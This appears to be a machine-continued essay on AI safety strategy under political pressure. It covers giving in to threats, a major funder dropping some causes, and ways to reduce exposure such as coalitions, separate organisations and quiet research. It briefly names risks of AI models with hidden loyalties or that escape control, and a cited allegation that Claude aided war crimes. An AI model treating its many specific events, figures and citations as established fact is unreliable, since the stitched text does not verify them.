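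AI safety could be such a community, as the experts' mistaken warnings to ControlAI suggest. The model also assumes that the groups make independent errors. But people in AI safety read the same forums and often share funders, so ten groups may all make the same mistake, such as being too cautious.

If only AI safety groups vote on whether to oppose a surveillance programme, the people under surveillance have no say. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same problem about projects that affect millions of outsiders, but do not resolve it.

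Asking other groups before starting a public campaign takes little effort, and the case for doing so is strong if its organizers will speak in the name of AI safety. The case is much weaker for a technical paper on testing models for hidden loyalties. Such a paper probably wouldn't cause a backlash, and voting on every one would slow the field down.

### Giving in to threats

Unlike the chance of an earthquake, the chance of a backlash depends partly on how a field responds to threats, because officials and companies can learn from its responses. If a field has a reputation for dropping subjects under threat, threatening it becomes an easy way to get rid of unwelcome research.

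Suppose an official loses 1 unit in effort and embarrassment by making a threat, gains 10 if the project is dropped, and can back down without further loss if the researchers refuse. The official then gains, on average, from threatening any group that gives in more than 10% of the time. One retreat may save a group's grant this year but bring threats to several other groups next year. The simple formula leaves out that loss because it treats each project separately.

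Governments have long argued about the same problem when deciding whether to pay ransoms. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) explains the argument that kidnappers will stop taking hostages for money or concessions if nobody ever gives in. It adds that some experienced negotiators disagree.

The evidence on whether concessions encourage kidnapping is mixed. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared groups of countries that made concessions more or less often. It estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013. However, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

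New America also describes how refusing concessions can harm hostages. France began to move towards a policy of no concessions in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database came after a failed rescue attempt that year. Refusing may protect future hostages, but it puts the current ones in more danger. A small charity that defies an agency for the good of the field would be in a similar position to the current hostages, though it would have less to lose.

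The comparison fails in one important way. A kidnapper wants a ransom and gains little from killing a hostage, but an official who wants a research project to end may achieve that by carrying out the threat, because researchers without money often stop. Standing firm deters an official only if retaliation would do the official more harm than good, for example by leading to a lawsuit or making the research famous. Hegseth carried out his threat when Anthropic refused, and the courts will partly determine whether the company's resistance makes officials hesitate next time.

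The timing of a group's decision to give up a subject also matters. Officials learn little from research that nobody proposed, but if a group announces a project, receives an angry call and drops the project a week later, officials learn that such calls work. The two arguments are therefore partly compatible. Groups can consult each other and reject risky projects before they start, as the unilateralist's curse suggests, but refuse to abandon a project already under way merely because somebody threatens them.

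The truce is only partial, because an agency with a fearsome enough reputation gets its way without threatening anyone. A field that avoids every subject such an agency might dislike has given in as completely as one that yields to threats. Standing firm also requires as much cooperation as restraint does. If four groups resist and a fifth gives in, officials will at least keep applying pressure. As Chatham House points out, the ransom argument also relies on solidarity among countries, and countries with much larger budgets than a think tank have failed to maintain it.

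### A funder that withdrew

In 2024, one of the field's largest donors made a decision that people often attribute to fear for its reputation, though the donor's own account is more complicated.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has supplied most of the money for the grants that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommends. In 2024 it announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not enter new ones by default. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation said it had stretched itself too thin and that each cause took up its leaders' time and energy. It told grantees that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and admitted it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

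The announcement didn't list the causes. They included the welfare of insects and wild animals and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. None of these threatens a government agency, so we can infer little from the decision about how a funder would respond to pressure from one. But the funder did turn down work for reasons other than how much good the work does.

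Moskovitz gave some of those reasons on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that he spends some energy on almost every cause, and that this is harder when he lacks conviction. That year he was putting up with "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", but he believed in that work. He had also thought for a long time about insect welfare and still wasn't convinced that insects deserved money more than chickens, cows or pigs did, so he wanted someone who felt strongly about the cause to take it over.

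So he kept doing the work that made him fear retaliation. He dropped other work, even though it brought smaller troubles, because he believed in it less. In terms of the formula, he accepted high exposure where D was high and refused lower exposure where D seemed small or doubtful. A reader who knew only the phrase about retribution could easily think he had dropped the work that made him fear retaliation.

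Responsibility mattered to Moskovitz too. He did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed, and he objected when others reduced this to worry about his reputation. He also thought the movement had become less appealing to other funders as it expanded into more of these areas. In the same discussion, he recalled how people in San Francisco blamed the foundation for supporting a controversial district attorney, when it had only given a grant, for unrelated work, to a group that supported the man years later. Donors evidently can't escape blame just by funding a project through an intermediary.

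His critics doubted that the cuts would protect anyone. One forum user said that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism was about AI risk or the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, while the abandoned causes had attracted very little. If so, the foundation gave up some D for almost no reduction in exposure. Others suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying the donors disliked the causes.

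The harshest criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that concern for the donor's reputation severely constrained Open Philanthropy from about 2023 or early 2024. By his account, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the foundation to argue for exceptions. One of the hosts calls the episode one-sided, and Habryka's own organisation had lost funding. A commenter who admitted knowing little of the background thought the donor objected to the rationalist community around LessWrong mainly on moral grounds, with reputation a secondary concern.

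Habryka's point about obviousness matters even if he is wrong about the motive. Staff who can't discuss a doubtful case with the person who decides will tend to reject it, and applicants who hear about this may not apply. The loss could then be much larger than the announced 5%. Moskovitz accepted another user's report that his decisions were having a chilling effect and said he had not intended it. He wanted more large donors in the field, partly so that people would stop treating his choices as everyone's.

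A dominant donor can in effect block a project alone, which is the reversed form of the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders of similar size considered research on digital minds, it would need only one of them to believe in it. When one foundation supplies most of the money, its doubts can end the work even if most experts think it worthwhile.

A donor's exposure can also differ from the field's. The foundation had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Critics feared this would push AI policy groups towards the Democrats, increasing polarisation and leaving the whole field more exposed whenever Republicans held power. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that other donors were willing to pay for such work and that good projects were scarcer than money. That is a fair answer about the grants, but a conservative founder who never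 applied might not have known the money was available.

The foundation later partly changed course. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, reported in 2025 that it was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. He did not think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working more with other donors.

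### Size first, exposure separately

Good Ventures did well to tell grantees that the cuts were not a verdict on their work. It was less helpful to other donors, who had to piece together from forum comments which causes had lost money and why. This experience suggests a working rule that anyone choosing risks should judge the size of the risk first, record the political exposure separately, and say openly which of the two decided the choice.

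A group that discusses how angry an agency would be before it estimates a risk may start to find the risk less likely. It can guard against this by writing down the size of the risk before anyone mentions politics, or by having different people assess the risk and the politics. Anyone who later lowers the estimate should be able to point to new evidence about the risk.

The record of exposure should be specific enough for a sceptic to check and dispute. It should state who would retaliate and how, which other groups would suffer, and what the field could expect from the same people if it left the subject alone. "The interior ministry funds four groups in our field and would probably cancel the grants of two" is more useful than "This seems politically dangerous", because a colleague who knows the ministry can say whether the cancellations are likely. Specific detail may also help people find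 a way to reduce the danger without dropping the subject.

Then the group can publish something like this: "We think AI-assisted state surveillance is one of the largest risks from AI. We aren't working on it, because our other projects depend on government access. We would like somebody else to lead that work."

Such honesty can invite threats, because a group that admits to avoiding a subject for political reasons shows officials that pressure works. Moskovitz had a related reason for saying little. He found that each explanation gave critics within effective altruism more to attack. These are real drawbacks, and a group needn't publish which official frightened it or how large a threat would change its mind. It can share those details privately with funders and with groups that might take over the work. But it should at least make clear that it didn't drop the subject because the risk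 was small.

Secrecy is easier to defend when a particular official has made a specific threat, because a public retreat would reward that official directly. Even then, the group should keep an accurate private record, because exposure changes faster than the size of most risks, as the foundation's partial reversal suggests. If a feared minister leaves office, the group can use the record to see at once which decisions to reopen.

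## Ways to lower exposure without dropping the risk

A group that thinks a risk is important can often reduce its political exposure while still working on that risk. It can let a better-protected organisation lead, keep the work separate from the rest of the field, describe it differently, find more allies or avoid publicity. In the model, each of these might lower the chance of a backlash or the share of the field's other work that a backlash would destroy. There is little direct evidence on how well any of them works, and all of them have drawbacks.

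### Letting civil liberties groups lead

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union already campaign against AI-assisted surveillance. If they lead the opposition, officials have less reason to blame the AI safety field, so a backlash against it is less likely.

These groups also know the subject better than most AI safety researchers do. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed in support of Anthropic, describes in detail what American agencies buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency admitted that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. X-Mode, a data company, paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating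 apps, and sold the location data to military customers. AI can match such records to people faster than any human analyst, even when the records have no names attached.

The remedies are well developed too. The ACLU supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) wants Congress to close this loophole, and the one for Americans' messages collected under Section 702, before it renews Section 702. An AI safety group would add very little by drafting the same bill.

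Civil liberties groups pay less attention to the risks specific to advanced AI. The brief's arguments concern bulk data, weak privacy laws and the public importance of Anthropic's stand. It explicitly leaves out autonomous weapons, and none of its headings concerns AI systems that escape human control or secretly obey one person. That is reasonable in a brief about surveillance, but EFF's general approach has a similar gap. EFF describes AI technologies as "general-purpose tools" and looks first to existing remedies, such as privacy lawsuits and transparency measures. It begins its policy on recent break-ins by AI systems with longstanding cybersecurity practices. These may well protect websites, but they don't explain why an AI system would attack one.

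Some digital rights groups would resist a change of focus. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously. But they think extreme positions about superintelligence undermine AI governance, and they want attention on accountability instead.

AI safety could therefore leave laws on data purchases to these groups and keep the technical problems they are unlikely to take up, such as testing models for hidden loyalties. It could also lend them experts. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* describes a similar arrangement in the Anthropic case, where dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities through Protect Democracy's AI for Democracy Action Lab. The court got their technical opinion without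 any AI safety organisation having to lead the case. This protects institutions better than individuals, though, because the scientists' employers and the government can still object to what they signed.

Experts who help another organisation also can't control what it says. The Center for Constitutional Rights (2026) describes a brief in which four organisations supported neither Anthropic nor the government. They argued that Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons overlooked the danger of semi-autonomous ones, and alleged that Claude was already helping the military commit war crimes in Iran. An AI safety researcher who advised these groups on targeting software might agree with them, but would be part of a much more hostile dispute than one about privacy law.

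### Separate organisations and separate money

If no outside group will do the contested work, the field can set up a new organisation to do it, with its own staff, board and donors. The separation may limit the damage to the rest of the field, even if it doesn't make an agency any less angry.

In the earlier model, a backlash destroyed 30% of other work worth 100 units, so a project that raised the chance of a backlash by ten percentage points caused an expected loss of 3 units. If moving the project to a separate organisation reduces the share destroyed to 10%, the expected loss falls to 1 unit. A surveillance project worth 2 units then goes from a net loss of 1 to a net gain of 1, before counting the expense of running another organisation.

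How much the boundary reduces the loss depends on whether opponents respect it. If there is a 50% chance that they ignore it and attack the whole field anyway, the average share lost is 20%, a loss of 2 units. The project then only breaks even, and paying for extra lawyers and accountants makes it a slight loss.

There is good reason to doubt that opponents would respect it. Leicht says in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior Trump administration officials watch where AI safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice from groups linked to its major funders. He gives no source, but his claim is consistent with how OpenAI treated several critics, demanding documents from them because it suspected Elon Musk was behind them. Transformer says the public also finds it very hard to tell AI safety from effective altruism, because the two share donors, conferences and many prominent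 people.

Leicht also mentions research on the "radical flank effect", in which a vocal activist group makes moderates in the same cause look more reasonable. Much of this research, including work on environmental protests, suggests that moderates can benefit if people see them as clearly distinct from the activists. He thinks moderate AI safety groups are very unlikely to be seen that way when the same funders support both them and the activists.

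When the CDC lost its money for gun research, criminologists with Justice Department grants kept studying guns. This suggests that separate funders matter more than separate names or offices. But separate funders are also the hardest of these to arrange in AI safety, where one foundation has supplied so much of the money.

Cutting ties with someone late is better than not doing it at all, but it can't undo the original connection. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, little more than two weeks after hiring him. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. Opponents can still use the hire to try to discredit the center, so it would have done better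 to check his public statements first.

### General rules instead of accusations

Much of the dispute over surveillance is about how people describe it. In the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*, caucus chair Greg Casar accused the Trump administration of wanting to use AI to spy on Americans without a warrant. A Republican legislator would find it hard to agree with that publicly. A rule barring agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain would cover much of the same conduct, and the same legislator could support it under a president of either party.

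Public opinion makes this approach look promising. EFF (2026) reports that 71% of American adults worry about how the government uses their data, and says privacy should be an "easy bipartisan issue". But it also reports that a bill against government data purchases passed the House in 2024 and then failed in the Senate. General language may help win support, but evidently doesn't guarantee it.

Mild framing also does less to calm an agency than to calm a political party. If a law stops the Defense Intelligence Agency from buying location data, the agency loses the data however politely campaigners described the problem. The discussion of *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* is a small example. markov had set government surveillance aside and proposed technical defences such as encryption, but a reader who looked at what the tools would do still predicted catastrophe for the field.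 The prediction doesn't show what an agency would do, only that mild framing didn't reassure this reader.

Campaigners can't leave out every awkward fact. The ACLU's brief is convincing largely because it names agencies and cites their own documents. Without such examples, legislators might reasonably ask what problem the new rule would solve. A sensible compromise is to propose a general rule, support it with public records about particular programmes, and avoid speculating about officials' motives.

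To keep AI safety out of party politics, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends using plain language about shared values, publishing expert statements signed by people from both parties, and giving journalists of different political leanings early access to reports. It also suggests a confidential database where AI companies could report safety incidents, modelled on one in aviation. If the database also covered misuse, a company could report a worrying request without publicly accusing its customer. This would work only where the company can see what customers do with its models, and Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude.

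The post draws its lessons from issues that mostly escaped partisan conflict, such as the ozone layer and aviation safety. Its author doesn't claim expertise in the subject and used language models to find and summarise the research. The lessons may also not apply to less cooperative institutions. Industry helped work out the solution for the ozone layer, but a security agency may be much less willing to help limit its own programmes.

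The post says gun control became much more partisan after a 1977 convention at which the NRA turned from hunting and marksmanship towards defending the right to bear arms. Supporters of gun control could hardly have prevented that by choosing better words. But the post adds that supporters of both parties still widely favour some rules, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. Polarisation can therefore badly harm a cause and still leave some measures possible.

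AI safety also has to deal with a divide from AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and unfair treatment. markov reported hearing that privacy was a concern for AI ethics but not necessarily for AI safety. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the stereotype of one camp that cares about present social harms and another that cares about extinction is mostly a caricature. They say people in both camps worry about competition between companies and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. People on the political left and right are also on both sides of the argument over uncontrollable AI.

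Bristow and colleagues warn that conflict is more likely to escalate when people sort themselves into two opposed groups. They recommend joint projects, empirical tests of disputed claims and more "surprising validators", people who speak up when they agree with the other side. For example, an AI safety researcher might support a civil liberties group's complaint about facial recognition. The paper cites research on conflict to support its warning about opposed groups, but it gives only examples of the remedies and doesn't measure whether they reduce hostility.

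The forum post implies more caution about joint projects, because it associates AI ethics with the left and recommends that AI safety stay neutral toward it, neither joining its movement nor opposing it. On surveillance, a coalition can avoid being associated with the left by including the right from the start. EFF filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in the Anthropic case jointly with the libertarian Cato Institute, a free-speech foundation, a technology industry group and an association of First Amendment lawyers. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) filed separately in support of Anthropic. These groups were defending free speech after the government had punished Anthropic, so they might not all support strict limits on how agencies use AI. But their filings show that groups that disagree about a great deal can oppose the same abuse.

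### A popular movement or narrow groups

Allies could protect AI safety by making it politically riskier to attack. People disagree about whether the field should therefore try to build a mass movement.

Leicht argued against this in 2025. He thinks a movement needs simple demands that stay the same, while good AI policy has to change with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a fixed limit on the computing power used for training, he believes their demand would already be unworkable. Campaigners would also struggle to show progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht expects that such a movement would drift towards jobs, the environment or general anger at technology companies, and that opponents would use its worst moments against the whole field.

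Leicht also fears that paying to organise public support would make real support look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks this happened partly because populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon seemed to speak for genuine public opposition. If safety funders had organised that opposition beforehand, defenders of the ban could have dismissed it. A politician learns much less from 5,000 protesters about whether other voters agree with them if a foundation recruited them all.

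Transformer made nearly the opposite case in the spring of 2026. It blamed public distrust on years of closed-door work and argued that industry lobbyists and populists had filled the gap. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence unless it joined forces with other constituencies. In a poll Transformer cited, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, while mass surveillance ranked fairly high. On this view, surveillance is one of the issues that could win the field allies, even though working on it might also provoke the field's most dangerous opponent.

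Leicht expects a movement to give opponents more to attack, and the backlash to also damage research groups that had nothing to do with the movement. McCoy's argument implies that the field may have more enemies, but that they will have a harder time hurting it because politicians will fear the voters who support it.

Events in 2026 partly support both. In April someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of the activist group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. This is the kind of association Leicht had warned about. Transformer replies that decades of climate activism haven't produced the violence one might expect, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. Congressional Republicans investigated groups in the popular campaign against data centres,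 as Leicht might have predicted. But industry-backed candidates lost most of the close races in November, which suggests that public anger can also protect a cause.

Leicht instead proposes narrow groups that each represent particular people, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth group with a campaign against child sexual abuse images. Encode's narrower identity didn't protect it from OpenAI's subpoena, but it may have helped limit the damage to others.

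Leicht and McCoy disagree less about surveillance than they first appear to. Civil liberties groups and their supporters existed long before AI safety had money to spend, so it would be hard to accuse the field of inventing them. AI safety can join their campaigns on particular laws without founding a movement, which avoids much of what worries Leicht and still gives McCoy some of the allies he wants.

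### Legitimacy and competence

Ngo thought that outsiders resist AI safety because it appears to seek power. To counter this, he proposed that the field do more work on legitimacy, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also wanted the field to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI risk and more about whether they are generally competent.

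Ngo's remedy, legitimacy, could lower the chance of a backlash from people who fear that AI safety groups want control for themselves. For example, a group might propose that courts and elected legislators inspect a government's AI systems, and give itself no role in the inspections. This would do much less to reduce opposition from an agency that objects to being inspected by anyone.

Following his advice on competence could address some of the complaints about AI safety's influence in Washington. If a programme trained capable officials with varied opinions about AI, rather than choosing people who already shared the field's fears, it would look less like an attempt to place allies in government. Capable officials might also handle a crisis better. The drawback is that some of them would study the arguments carefully and reject the field's proposals.

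Ngo later said that people in AI safety should stop thinking it is their job to ensure that everything goes well, because that belief pushes them to control others. He wanted them to make contributions that would help if the rest of the world cooperated. A researcher who studies surveillance, for example, could publish a good test and let legislators decide what to do with it. Nobody has measured whether such restraint reduces hostility, and the people left to make the decisions may make bad ones.

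### Quiet research

The commenter who replied to markov wanted the research to continue with less danger to AI safety, but didn't explain how. The obvious method is to avoid attention. An agency can't retaliate against work it hasn't noticed, and officials are less likely to feel humiliated by a private memo than by a newspaper story.

Publicity can also do harm without any backlash. Transformer concedes that AI safety's early secrecy had a good reason, which was to avoid starting a race to build superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the field's fears to a wide audience and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. A detailed paper on how a president could use AI to seize power might likewise inspire someone to try it.

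But concealment can make a backlash much worse if it is exposed. In the model, suppose that open work on surveillance raises the chance of a backlash from 10% to 20%, which adds 3 units of expected loss. Secret work adds no loss while it stays secret. If somebody exposes it, the chance of a backlash rises to 40% and the share lost rises from 30% to 50%, because people wonder what else the field is hiding. Exposure then adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 − 3 = 17 units of expected loss. With these invented numbers, secrecy does more harm than openness if the chance of exposure is above about 18%.

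That calculation assumes that secret research is as useful as public research, which is generous. Legislators can't act on a report they never see, and other researchers can't find its mistakes. If secrecy cuts the project's value from 2 units to 1, it is worth doing secretly only if the chance of exposure is below about 6%. Few groups could be that confident, because a lawsuit or congressional inquiry can force them to hand over years of emails, and an intelligence agency is probably even harder to hide from.

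Silence may also weaken a group's legal position. EFF points out that the California ruling for Anthropic left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Anthropic won its claim because the government had punished it for speaking. A company that quietly refused the same work might avoid some of the anger but find retaliation harder to challenge.

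Groups can avoid attention without hiding anything. A researcher can publish a paper on surveillance under an accurate title, name the funders and skip the press release. Most officials will never read the paper, and those who do can see what it is about and who funded it.
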